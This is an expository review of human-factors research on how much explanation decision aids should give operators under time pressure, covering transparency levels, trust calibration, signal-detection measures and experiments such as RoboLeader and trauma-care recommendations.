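# Explaining machine recommendations to a human crew member: how much detail an operator can use, and when debriefing improves trust

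## Recommendations, explanations and calibrated trust

A decision aid is a computer system that recommends an action or a diagnosis and leaves the choice to a person, the operator. Operators work with such systems in aviation, defence, healthcare and industrial process control, as well as aboard spacecraft and in their control teams. Many decision aids can also explain their recommendations. Explanations let the operator check the advice, but there may be very little time to read them.

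In a laboratory task reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 undergraduates chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send to a search area. Each vehicle had scores for travel time, fuel consumption and how easily outsiders could discover it, and on-screen percentages showed how much each score counted on that mission. A decision aid called the Recommender combined the weighted scores and proposed one vehicle as Plan A. The student had 25 seconds to accept Plan A or choose the other vehicle, Plan B, and a missing answer counted as wrong. The Recommender proposed the wrong vehicle on a quarter of the missions. In some of these cases, its calculation left out a condition that the student could see on the map, such as rain on a vehicle's route.

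If the screen shows only the name of the proposed vehicle, an operator who doubts the recommendation has to redo the calculation before the 25 seconds run out. Suppose the screen also shows a bar chart of the final scores, with symbols above each bar for the conditions included in that score. The map shows a rain symbol but the chart doesn't, so an operator who compares them can see that the system wrongly left rain out of the scores. The chart is an explanation, which is information about why a system recommends or does something. Explanation is one part of transparency, the degree to which a system lets the operator see its state, its reasons and its predictions.

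Reading the chart can also add to workload, the total mental demand of the operator's tasks, and operators in the field usually have more to do than pick a vehicle. But the chart can support situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley described in 1995 as perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what comes next. Here that means noticing the rain, understanding that it slows the vehicle, and expecting the vehicle to arrive late.

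After fifty missions, the operator may have learned that the Recommender tends to overlook weather. This is a mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves and why. It changes how much explanation the operator needs, because someone who expects this fault can go straight to the map. Operators build mental models by trial and error and in training. They can also build them in a debrief, a structured review after the mission of what the crew and the machine did and why, without having to answer within 25 seconds.

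### Three levels of transparency

Many researchers use the SAT model to describe which information a display gives and which it leaves out. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the model in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. They took Endsley's three parts of situation awareness and asked what a machine would have to show to support each part of an operator's awareness of the machine itself. The sample sentences below are invented for the vehicle task.

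- **Level 1** covers what the system is doing or proposing, including its current state and goals. "Send surface vehicle 2 to the search area by the coastal route."
- **Level 2** covers why: the reasoning behind the proposal and the constraints that shaped it. "Vehicle 2 uses less fuel than vehicle 1, and fuel counts for 80% of this mission."
- **Level 3** covers what the system expects to happen, with the likelihood of success and any uncertainty in the forecast. "Vehicle 2 should arrive in 12 minutes, or up to 15 if the wind rises."

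The levels are separate kinds of information, although their numbering suggests a sequence and experimenters often add them cumulatively. A display can show a forecast without giving reasons, whereas a person in Endsley's model must perceive and understand a situation before predicting it. Chen and colleagues thought that an operator under time pressure might need only the proposed action and the expected outcome, levels 1 and 3.

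In the NASA study *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* (Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, 2016), 12 airline pilots worked at a simulated ground station where a flight planner recommended diversion airports for aircraft that could not land where planned. The simplest display gave the airport, runway and approach. A fuller one added a forecast, such as a 55% chance of completing the approach and landing under current conditions. Only the fullest display added the reasons for the recommendation. In SAT terms, the forecast came second and the reasons last. The researchers warned that the reasons could do harm if a pilot spent too long taking them in.

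However, if the display skips level 2, the operator can't see which conditions went into a forecast. In the rain case, a forecast that leaves out the rain looks just like one that includes it, so the operator can't spot the gap. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a later review of work on the model, describes the reverse case, in which a machine plans around three constraints but the operator has intelligence reports, unavailable to the machine, showing that one constraint no longer matters. If the display doesn't show the machine's reasons, the operator may never realise that the plan is worse than it could be. The review also extends the SAT model so that information flows both ways and the operator can correct the machine's assumptions as well as read them.

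Chen and colleagues expected extra information to raise workload because the operator has more to read and process. They thought level 3 could partly offset this, since the system works out the chances of success for the operator. In their 2014 report, which set out a model and some display designs, they called for experiments to test whether this saves as much work as the extra information adds.

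### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

The usual argument against judging an explanation by whether it increases operators' trust in the machine rests on the distinction between trust and reliance. This argument goes back to *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review on which much of the later research builds. Lee and See define trust as an attitude: the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. Reliance is what the operator then does, whether accepting, checking or rejecting the advice.

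An operator's beliefs about a machine shape their attitude toward it, the attitude shapes what they intend to do, and they act on that intention if circumstances allow. Other factors can intervene at each step. An operator may trust an automatic system but have no time to engage it, or doubt its advice but accept it because three other tasks are waiting. Self-confidence also matters, since people who rate their own skill highly and the machine's poorly tend to do the job by hand.

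Researchers have to measure trust and reliance separately. Sadler and colleagues measured trust with a seven-item questionnaire and reliance with computer logs. The logs recorded whether a pilot opened the weather broadcasts and approach charts behind a recommendation, whether the pilot asked about other airports, and whether the aircraft finally went where the planner advised. The planner's recommendation was always the best one available by its own risk calculation, so the study could detect more agreement but could not test whether pilots would reject clearly bad advice.

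Lee and See want operators to have calibrated trust, which is trust that matches what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust, and it leads to overreliance, where the operator accepts advice that should be rejected. An operator with too little trust rejects good advice, which is underreliance. Much of the literature calls these two errors misuse and disuse. Their example of overreliance is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. For underreliance, they cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

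For the vehicle task, an operator needs more than a correct overall level of trust. An operator who correctly believes that the Recommender is right three times in four still does not know whether to accept the plan on the screen. Lee and See add two further properties. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability; it is poor if an aid goes from excellent to mediocre and the operator's trust barely changes. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of to the system as a whole. An operator who trusts the fuel figures but distrusts the travel times, especially in bad weather, has trust with high specificity and will probably notice that the rain is missing.

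Lee and See name three kinds of information on which an operator can base trust: how well the automation has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. An on-screen explanation mostly covers how it works. The automation's past performance and intended purpose do not change during a 25-second decision, so an operator could probably learn much about both at another time.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes it as deferring to the system's output even when contradictory evidence is available, which fits the student who accepts Plan A despite the rain on the map. The bias can lead an operator to miss a problem because no alert came, or to follow a recommendation despite signs that it is wrong. High workload and inexperience encourage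 it, as does a machine that is nearly always right, because the operator has little reason to keep checking.

Explanations do not always fix this. If an explanation reveals that a system is weak, trust should fall, and Chen and colleagues say they do not expect trust to rise with transparency. But people also respond to how information looks. Lee and See cite work in which pilots became more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures, and other work in which more realistic images raised both trust and reliance. A well-written reason could plausibly have the same effect on a reader who does not check it against anything. Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust.

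### One hundred recommendations

In a hypothetical example, a decision aid makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. An operator who rejects a wrong recommendation makes the right choice, and one who rejects a right recommendation makes an error. Operator A accepts every recommendation. Operator B checks them but makes some mistakes. Operator C reads fluent explanations, finds them persuasive and rejects very few recommendations.

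| Operator | Good advice accepted (of 80) | Bad advice accepted (of 20) | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| B | 72 | 5 | 72 + 15 = 87 |
| C | 79 | 17 | 79 + 3 = 82 |

C would report more trust than B on a questionnaire but makes worse decisions. B rejected fifteen bad recommendations and eight good ones. C rejected only three bad recommendations and one good one, and so finished barely ahead of A, who did not think about the advice at all. The students in the vehicle experiment showed a milder form of C's pattern. The fuller display raised their trust and their acceptance of good advice but not their rejection of bad advice.

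Signal detection theory, a set of methods for measuring how well people tell a signal from noise, separates bias from sensitivity, which the totals combine. Bias is the operator's general inclination to say yes. B accepts 77 recommendations out of 100, and C accepts 96. Sensitivity is how well the operator tells good advice from bad. It is usually measured as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of good advice accepted, F is the share of bad advice accepted, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. This gives z(72/80) − z(5/20), or about 2.0, for B and z(79/80) − z(17/20), or about 1.2, for C. A helpful explanation should raise sensitivity rather than merely shift bias by persuading operators to accept more advice.

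B's lead depends on some assumptions. The first is that rejecting bad advice always leads to the right choice, which is true when there are only two vehicles. With twenty possible routes, an operator can reject a wrong plan and pick another wrong one. Chen and colleagues list this outcome separately in their table of operator decisions. If B finds the right alternative in only 8 of the 15 cases, B's score drops to 80, and checking the advice is no better than accepting all of it, as A does.

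The reliability of the aid matters just as much. Let r be the share of recommendations that are right, and suppose B still accepts 90% of the good advice and rejects 75% of the bad. B is then right in 0.90r + 0.75(1 − r) of all cases, while A is right in r of them. The two are equal when r is about 0.88. With an aid that is right 95% of the time, B would be right in about 89% of cases and A in 95%, so B, who looked prudent in the earlier example, would now be relying on the aid too little. Lee and See make the general point that relying on imperfect automation can be reasonable even though some outcomes will be wrong. Calibration is relative to a particular machine, so an operator who moves to a more reliable one has to learn to trust it more.

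The count also weights all errors equally. If accepting a bad recommendation can lose a vehicle and rejecting a good one only wastes some fuel, B's caution may be the better choice even with the better aid. The count leaves out time as well. B had to compare the advice with something else to make each of the fifteen catches, and an operator with 25 seconds, or with other tasks waiting, may not have time to do that.

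People who design decision aids or train operators to use them still need to know how much detail helps an operator before a decision is due, and how much of the rest can wait until the mission is over.

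## How much an operator can take in before the decision is due

An operator with a deadline has a fixed number of seconds to notice the advice, read the explanation, check the advice against the situation and respond. Returning to the interrupted tasks also takes time. This happens after the deadline, so it delays those tasks but doesn't reduce the time for reading.

### A time budget

Suppose the operator is already looking at the screen when the advice appears, and needs 8 seconds in total to check and respond. A 12-second window then leaves 4 seconds for reading, and a 25-second window leaves 17. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at 238 words a minute, or about 4 a second. At that speed the operator can read about 16 words in the short window and 68 in the long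 one.

The three sample sentences for the SAT levels in the vehicle task have 12, 16 and 15 words. An operator with 25 seconds could read all three with 6 seconds to spare. An operator with 12 seconds could read any one of them, though the 16-word sentence giving the reasons would take all the available reading time. If the display has to include the 12-word recommendation, it has room for four more words, such as "Uses 20% less fuel."

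The short window is about half as long as the long one but leaves less than a quarter of the reading time, because checking and responding take 8 seconds in both. A small error in the assumptions therefore matters much more in the short window. If the operator is looking elsewhere and needs 2 seconds to notice the advice, the allowance halves to 8 words in the short window but falls only to 60 in the long one. A designer would have to time real operators at their own consoles to replace these assumed figures.

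Four words a second is probably a high estimate for someone reading numbers and abbreviations between other tasks. Spoken explanations leave the operator's eyes free but take longer. In *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate*, participants read silently at 252 words a minute and aloud at 160. A spoken explanation at 160 words a minute would fit about 11 words into 4 seconds.

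Counting words is less useful for charts and symbols. Students in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reached correct decisions faster with the fuller display, although it gave them more to look at. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports the same effect and attributes it to using icons and graphics, where most earlier studies had used text. A good chart may spare the operator some checking and so shorten the 8 seconds, as well as using some of the other 4.

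### When an explanation is worth its seconds

An explanation can fit into the window and still cost more than it brings. It is worth showing now if

Δp × V > t × c

where Δp is the gain in the probability of a right decision, V is how much more a right decision is worth than a wrong one, t is the number of seconds of attention the explanation takes, and c is what each of those seconds would be worth on other tasks. If the right side is larger, the explanation should wait.

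If an explanation gets an operator who accepts everything, like A, to check as well as B did, the probability of a right decision rises from 0.80 to 0.87, a gain of 7 units on a decision worth 100. When attention is worth 1 unit a second, four seconds of reading takes attention worth 4 units, so the explanation is worth giving. If a second alarm raises the value of attention to 2.5 units a second, the same four seconds are worth 10 units, and the system should delay the explanation even though its content is as good as before.

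In this example, the explanation breaks even when each second of delay loses 7 ÷ 4, or 1.75 units. A designer could also shorten the text. If each second loses 2.5 units, the explanation is worth showing if the operator can read it in under 2.8 seconds, which allows about 11 words, provided that the short version keeps the whole gain.

With an aid that is right 98% of the time, even perfect checking can raise the probability of a correct decision by only 0.02. On a decision worth 100 units, that gain is worth 2 units, or two seconds at the lower rate of 1 unit per second. If V is 1,000, the gain is worth 20 units and a longer explanation may be justified.

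In *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, an older paper that went online in 2013, Horvitz applied decision theory to displays for monitoring complex systems. He defined the expected value of revealed information and described software that could use such measures to control how much a display shows in real time. His example was a monitoring application at NASA's Mission Control Center in Houston.

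The hard part is knowing the four quantities. Software can count words, but to estimate Δp it would need information about what the operator already knows, and it may have no access to the second alarm. Δp can also be negative if a persuasive explanation leads the operator to accept bad advice. People do seem to weigh trade-offs of this kind themselves. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could pay a financial penalty to check an aid's advice with a calculator, and they checked more often when the decision was riskier.

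### Twelve seconds instead of twenty-five

If time pressure harms operators mainly by leaving them too little information, a more transparent display might offset the harm. Tatasciore and Loft tested this in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, using a similar vehicle task. They varied the transparency of the advice and had participants accept or reject it after either 12 or 25 seconds.

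Participants used the advice less accurately under the shorter deadline and reported a higher workload. Higher transparency improved accuracy and raised ratings of trust and usability, but it did not reduce the harm from time pressure.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that participants with a plain display decide correctly on 80% of missions when they have 25 seconds and 72% when they have 12. If transparency adds 6 points at each deadline, the figures become 86% and 78%, so accuracy is still 8 points lower at the shorter deadline. If transparency had removed the harm of the shorter deadline, participants would have reached 86% at 12 seconds as well.

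Tatasciore and Loft concluded that time pressure can affect how people process highly transparent information. Their result counts against relying on a better display to make up for a shorter deadline, although the experiment could have missed a modest difference in the benefit between the two speeds. If a system can issue its advice 13 seconds earlier, that is worth doing whatever the display looks like.

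Time pressure also changes what people do with advice. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked online participants to choose medicines for sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and its own treatment rules, so the task was a logic puzzle with all the information on the screen. The machine recommended a medicine and gave a very short reason, an intermediate symptom that led to its choice. It recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a workable but inferior one about 20%, and a wrong one the rest of the time.

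In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes with or without timers. The timers showed the time left in the session and a suggested limit of 60 seconds per puzzle, which participants could exceed. Some participants saw the recommendation and the reason for it at once, some saw them only after giving a first answer, and others had no help or a random mixture. Participants scored 1 for the best medicine and 0.5 for the inferior one.

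| Help | Score, no timers | Seconds per puzzle, no timers | Score, timers | Seconds per puzzle, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 86 | 0.51 | 44 |
| Advice at once | 0.77 | 76 | 0.74 | 41 |
| Advice after a first answer | 0.79 | 79 | 0.76 | 55 |

Without advice, the average score was 0.15 lower with timers than without. When people saw advice immediately, the score was only 0.03 lower with timers, so the advice helped more under time pressure. But people with timers also checked it less. Those who saw the advice immediately followed wrong or inferior recommendations 59% of the time with timers, compared with 41% without. The rate was 44% among people with timers who answered before seeing the advice.

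Which arrangement is better depends on how much the operator's attention is worth. Under time pressure, answering first took 14 seconds longer and raised the score by 0.02, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Even taken at face value, that gain would be worth 2 units on a decision worth 100, so answering first would be worthwhile only if a second of attention were worth less than about 0.14 units. This comparison would change if following bad advice did much more damage than the scoring allows for. Swaroop and colleagues always gave the reason together with the recommendation, so how much the reason itself contributed is unknown.

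In the first experiment, 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Once they had worked under time pressure, they kept up the pace in the blocks without timers. This matters for training because an operator who has learned to decide quickly may not slow down to read when there is time.

### Advice that arrives after the decision

In an emergency the machine is often still collecting data while the operator is deciding. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied this in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* with 35 surgeons, physicians and other medical providers from six US health systems. In 12 simulated cases, participants had to decide whether an injured child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. A voice reported the findings for 73 to 108 seconds, as in a real trauma room, and participants then had 30 seconds to finish.

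In some cases participants had no machine support. In others, a display collected the findings as the voice reported them and marked abnormal values, a function the researchers call information synthesis. A third version added risk predictions and recommendations at the end of the report. The researchers simulated the system and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with synthesis and recommendations together as without support (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). Synthesis alone gave an odds ratio of 1.26, which was compatible with no effect, and the two kinds of support did not differ reliably. Neither changed how long participants took. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, found a similar pattern in a vehicle task, where additional information improved decisions only when a recommendation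 came with it.

The timing of the answers makes it less certain that a recommendation uses scarce seconds better than a summary of the evidence. Participants often answered before the report was over, and in 134 of the 408 decisions assigned a recommendation, they had moved to the next case before the recommendation appeared. After seeing a correct recommendation, they changed a wrong answer to the right one in only 15 of 306 decisions. Accuracy did not detectably depend on whether the recommendation was right.

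The two displays were also identical until the voice stopped, yet final answers chosen before that point were right 64% of the time with recommendations and 55% with synthesis alone. Part of this gap arises because participants who later corrected a mistake are not counted in the earlier group, but 15 corrections are too few to explain all of it. The mix of cases or chance probably contributed to the advantage of the recommendations.

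The delay is still a problem for designers. A system that waits for the full examination can give better advice, but a third of the decisions in this experiment would have been made before that advice arrived. Earlier advice would be based on less evidence. Adding an explanation to advice that arrives too late doesn't slow the decision, but it doesn't improve it either.

Mastrianni and colleagues had first asked 19 physicians what such a display should contain. Seventeen wanted the recommended intervention, 15 wanted its probability, and 15 wanted the patient data behind it. Only three wanted to know how the developers had built the model, and only three wanted to know how well it performed. Yet some participants in the later experiment ignored the recommendations partly because nobody had told them how the system was trained. That information is the same for every patient, so physicians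 need not read it while they are watching the patient's vital signs.

### Shorter explanations

Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025), in *Less or More*, measured how much time shortening an explanation saves. Their 44 participants watched 30-second first-person videos and imagined doing what they saw, such as cooking or hiking. A simulated smartwatch on the computer screen then recommended a digital action, which the participant accepted or dismissed. Each person made 40 decisions, with no deadline.

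The unstructured explanation was ordinary scrollable text. The structured one gave only four items: the user's presumed goal, activity, location and the object in use. Compared with no explanation, the text delayed participants' actions by about 4.6 (apparently seconds) and the structured version by 1.9. A third version, which hid the structured explanation behind a button unless the machine's confidence was low, delayed them by 2.7.

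An operator with 4 seconds to read would not have time to finish the text but could read the four items in about 2 seconds. Participants also reported that the structured versions took less mental effort to read, but they tended to be less satisfied with them because they missed the text's detail and natural wording. A designer who relied only on satisfaction ratings could choose an explanation too long to read in the time available.

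Participants accepted about 7 percentage points more recommendations with the structured explanation always on screen than with no explanation. This may mean that they recognised more of the good recommendations or, as with operator C, only that the explanation made them more agreeable. Wang and colleagues measured acceptance but did not score the choices as right or wrong, so their experiment can't show which is true.

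### How long people actually look

A budget gives the most an operator could read, but *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) found that people often read much less. In this online study, 283 participants predicted whether university students would finish their degrees or drop out. They answered once, saw the machine's suggestion with or without an explanation, and then gave a final answer. There was no deadline, and the machine was right in 73% of cases.

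The researchers hid an instruction inside one explanation to test attention. Of the participants who saw that explanation and passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction. Participants who answered quickly were no less accurate than the others, which counts against the researchers' first suspicion that people weren't taking the task seriously. The explanation also came with a suggestion that matched everyone's first answer, so participants had little reason to study the explanation.

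Decision times also supported this interpretation. When the machine agreed with participants, they took only 54% as long to give their final answer as when it disagreed. The study did not track where they looked, but it is hard to read an explanation closely in about half the time.

Looking only briefly at an explanation can be sensible when the operator already agrees with the machine. Participants' first answers were right 65.5% of the time, and the machine's were right 73% of the time. If their errors were independent, an answer they shared would be right about 84% of the time (0.655 × 0.73 / (0.655 × 0.73 + 0.345 × 0.27)). When they disagreed, the machine would be right only about 59% of the time, so an explanation could reveal far more mistakes, and Δp would be larger. But people and machines can make the same mistakes for the same reasons. An operator who also forgot the rain will not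 be surprised by a plan that ignores it, and is likely to skip the explanation that could have revealed the error.

Format affected decision time even more. All three formats conveyed the same information about which facts had influenced the prediction. Compared with no explanation, highlighting those facts in the data table multiplied decision time by 1.9, a bar chart by 3.2 and a written text by 4.0. From the statistical model's baseline of about 4 seconds, a decision would take roughly 16 seconds with the text, longer than the 12-second window, and between 7 and 8 seconds with highlighting. Highlighting may have been faster because participants were already familiar with the table.

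The text took the most time of the three formats but did little to help participants tell right advice from wrong. When the machine disagreed with them, participants were far more likely to change their answer if they had a text or a chart. Among people with no previous experience of AI, those who read the text switched in 77% of the cases where the machine was right and 73% of those where it was wrong. That is a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.1, close to accepting advice at random. Readers with AI experience did somewhat better, at 51% and 37%, or a d′ of about 0.4. These are descriptive comparisons of small subgroups, and the researchers did not test them formally.

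## What more detail does to accuracy, reliance and trust

Participants in Spillner and colleagues' experiment could barely tell right advice from wrong, even with a written explanation. In some other experiments, each added layer of detail improved decisions, while in others it changed nothing or led people to accept more bad advice. Researchers usually display only the recommendation at first, then add reasons, a forecast and the uncertainty in that forecast, one step at a time. But the information they add at each step varies greatly between experiments, as do the mistakes the operator has to catch.

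### Reasons, forecasts and uncertainty

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016), participants commanded a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles through a computer interface. For every mission, a software agent recommended a first plan and a backup. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different level of transparency in each block. In three missions per block, the agent was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. Someone who always took the first plan would have been right 62.5% of the time.

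Performance, trust ratings and usability ratings all rose with the level of transparency. Workload did not increase on subjective or objective measures, and participants took no longer to respond. Mercado and colleagues contrasted this with earlier research, in which performance and trust calibration improved but workload and response times increased.

Explanations are well suited to exposing errors the agent makes because it lacks information the operator has. If the agent gives speed as its reason for a coastal route, an operator who has read the commander's order to stay hidden can see the conflict at once.

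Each block has only three wrong missions, so a single lapse changes a participant's rejection rate by 33 percentage points. The averages across participants are still informative, but the design provides little evidence about how any one operator responds to more detail.

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) used a similar set-up for a base defence task in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*. The basic display mapped the vehicles' locations and the proposed routes, and the next one added an explanation. Both teams also studied uncertainty about the surroundings, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, adding information about this uncertainty to a transparent display can have benefits, including more acceptance of good advice.

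Showing operators a machine's uncertainty affects their trust differently from showing its reasons. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that adding uncertainty to the interface did not raise operators' trust any further. *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2017) found that transparency improved performance, usability and trust, but that showing uncertainty could lower usability and trust.

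A lower trust rating isn't necessarily a bad result, because an operator who learns that a forecast is less reliable than it looked should trust it less.

### A reason helped, but a time stamp didn't

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people become less complacent when a software agent gives reasons for its recommendations. Complacency was measured as the number of wrong recommendations a person accepted. In the first of two experiments, 60 people with an average age of 21 supervised a simulated convoy of one crewed vehicle, one uncrewed ground vehicle and one uncrewed aircraft. An agent called RoboLeader proposed 18 route changes, six of them wrong, over three half-hour missions.

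Icons on a map marked possible hazards on the convoy's planned route. Command then told participants by text message whether a hazard was real or had cleared, so they could have judged every proposal without RoboLeader. But they were also watching camera feeds for threats, answering questions from command and reading a message about every 30 seconds, some meant for other units.

The researchers randomly assigned 20 people to each of three kinds of message. The shortest only recommended changing the route. The second added the reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. The third gave the reason and how long ago RoboLeader had received the report, for example one, four or six hours.

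People who saw only the recommendation accepted an average of 3.25 of the six wrong proposals. Those who also saw the reason accepted 1.14, and those who saw both the reason and the age of the report accepted 2.65. The second group's average differed from each of the others by a statistically significant amount. Seeing the reason didn't slow people down. They took about 7.5 seconds to decide with it and 7.6 without it.

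The reason probably helped because it gave participants something to check. A participant who reads that the detour is due to a possible bomb can look for a message from command about it. If command has reported the area clear, the proposal is out of date.

It is less clear why adding the report's age undid most of this. Wright and colleagues had included it to encourage participants to judge the quality of the information. They concluded that it created ambiguity, because participants knew how old a report was but not how confident to be in it, and that participants responded by deferring to RoboLeader. Overload seems a less likely explanation, although the researchers also describe participants as overwhelmed by too much information. The time stamp was only a few characters long, and overall workload did not differ reliably between the groups. Participants who saw it reported less frustration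 and time pressure than those who saw the reason alone, although these differences did not meet the researchers' stricter threshold for multiple comparisons. The ambiguity explanation is also an inference, because the experiment did not measure ambiguity directly.

A relevant detail can leave someone less sure what to do. RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, so before the participant read any details, the odds that a proposal was wrong were 1 to 2. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a piece of evidence appears with wrong proposals than with right ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of wrong proposals and 30% of right ones rest on old reports. The ratio is 2, so for a participant who learns that a proposal rests on old reports, the odds become 1 to 1, and the proposal is as likely to be wrong as right.

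Under the same assumptions, a recent report lowers the chance that the proposal is wrong to about 22%. Rejecting the proposal is therefore never the better choice for a person who uses only the time stamp, and that person would do no better than one who accepted every proposal. A message that the named hazard has cleared is much stronger evidence. If it appears with 90% of wrong proposals and 5% of right ones, it is 18 times as likely with a wrong proposal, and it raises the odds that the proposal is wrong to 9 to 1.

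The instructions also gave doubtful participants a good reason to accept the proposed route, because Wright and colleagues had told them it was at least as safe as the original. An unnecessary detour would then have looked like a much smaller mistake than ignoring a real bomb. If the detour could have been dangerous, the same ambiguity might have made people more cautious about accepting it.

The time stamp didn't affect everyone in the same way. Nine of the 20 people who saw only the reason accepted no wrong proposals, compared with six of the 20 who also saw the time stamp and two of the 20 who saw neither. Twelve people in the experiment made all 18 decisions correctly, and half of them were in the time-stamp group. Some participants apparently used the time stamp well or ignored it, while others accepted RoboLeader's proposals much more often.

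The middle message's advantage is less clear in total scores. Out of 18 decisions, participants got 14.1 right on average when the message gave no reason, 15.7 when it gave a reason, and 14.7 when it also gave the time stamp. Accepting every proposal would have scored 12. The gain from adding a reason narrowly missed statistical significance, and the drop after adding the time stamp was not significant either.

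Trust in RoboLeader was lower when accuracy was higher. On a scale from 12 to 84, average trust was 58.6 without a reason, 54.4 with one and 61.6 with the time stamp. Only the difference between the last two groups was statistically significant. The pattern makes sense, because people who don't notice a mistake have no reason to rate the system lower for it.

### Richer information about both routes

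In the first experiment, participants knew nothing about the hazards on the proposed detour. For the second, Wright and colleagues recruited another 60 people and put icons for both routes on the map. They also made the explanations much longer. RoboLeader now listed the events on each route and the weight it had given each one, and the third group again saw the age of the reports.

| Experiment and message | Bad advice accepted (of 6) | Good advice rejected (of 12) | Right decisions (of 18) | Approximate d′ |
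|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: recommendation only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 14.1 | 1.4 |
| First: with reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 15.7 | 2.2 |
| First: with reason and age of report | 2.65 | 0.75 | 14.7 | 1.7 |
| Second: recommendation only | 1.00 | 3.75 | 13.2 | 1.5 |
| Second: with reasons | 0.90 | 3.80 | 13.3 | 1.5 |
| Second: with reasons and age of report | 1.50 | 3.10 | 13.4 | 1.3 |

The d′ values are rough because they come from group averages instead of each person's results. In the first experiment, the published errors and scores are also inconsistent with each other by up to 0.2 of a decision.

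Even without an explanation, people in the second experiment, who had a fuller map, accepted only one wrong proposal on average, compared with 3.25 in the first. But they also rejected 3.75 good proposals instead of 0.85, and their sensitivity was about the same, at 1.5 compared with 1.4. They accepted about 9 of the 18 proposals, while the earlier group accepted about 14 and the ideal was 12. The extra information seems to have made people more suspicious but no better at telling good proposals from wrong ones. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments used separate samples and the choice was probably harder in the second.

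Reasons made almost no difference here. This may be partly because participants already accepted few wrong proposals, which left little room for improvement. But they also rejected almost a third of the good proposals, and reasons didn't help with those either. The change in task may also explain the result. In the first experiment, one message from command could settle whether a named hazard was gone. In the second, participants had to weigh hazards on two routes against each other, and they couldn't tell from a list of RoboLeader's weights whether the weights were right.

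The results only weakly support the report summary's claim that the time stamp again encouraged complacency, with worse performance and shorter decision times. The time-stamp group made the most correct decisions, by a negligible margin, and its overall decision time was the same as that of the group given only reasons. It made its wrong decisions about 2.6 seconds faster, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Trust was nearly identical in all three groups.

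The two experiments show that the length of an explanation is a poor predictor of its value. In the first, giving reasons in a few words prevented about two wrong acceptances per person, while a much longer explanation in the second prevented almost none. The longer explanation also seems to have added about 1.7 seconds to each decision, although this difference was not statistically significant.

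The previous section's rule for when an explanation is worth showing leads to the same conclusion. In the first experiment, the reason raised the share of right decisions by 1.6 in 18, or about 9 percentage points, with no measurable increase in time. In the second, it raised the share by 0.1 in 18, or about 0.6 points. On a decision worth 100 units, that gain would justify 1.7 seconds of reading only if a second of attention were worth less than about a third of a unit. Those seconds didn't delay the simulated mission, which paused while participants chose, but a real convoy would keep moving while the operator read.

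### Telling the operator how sure the machine is

A confidence label is a very short way to convey uncertainty. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the vehicle experiment from the opening section, 67 of the 131 students also saw a label showing whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each proposal. They learned in training that "highly" meant 90% and "somewhat" meant 60%. The other 64 students saw no label.

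Overall, the labels made no difference to accuracy, decision time, workload, trust or usability, but the students clearly paid attention to them. When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, they took longer, reported a higher workload, and rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice. Their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell good advice from bad, stayed the same.

The percentages help to explain this. The Recommender was right 75% of the time overall, and the two labels appeared about equally often. Of 100 recommendations, 50 would be labeled "highly confident", of which 45 would be right, and 50 "somewhat confident", of which 30 would be right. A student who accepted all 100 would be right 75 times, while one who rejected every "somewhat confident" recommendation would be right only 65 times, because those recommendations were still right 60% of the time.

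*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* discusses an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter, which had a better result with pilots deciding how to respond to ice on the aircraft. The aid was right in 89% of high-confidence cases but only 25% of low-confidence ones. With an equal mix of the two and only two options, accepting high-confidence advice and rejecting low-confidence advice would give 82 right decisions out of 100, compared with 57 for accepting everything. Many pilots did simply reject low-confidence advice. This works if low-confidence advice is probably wrong, although it also rejects the quarter that is right.

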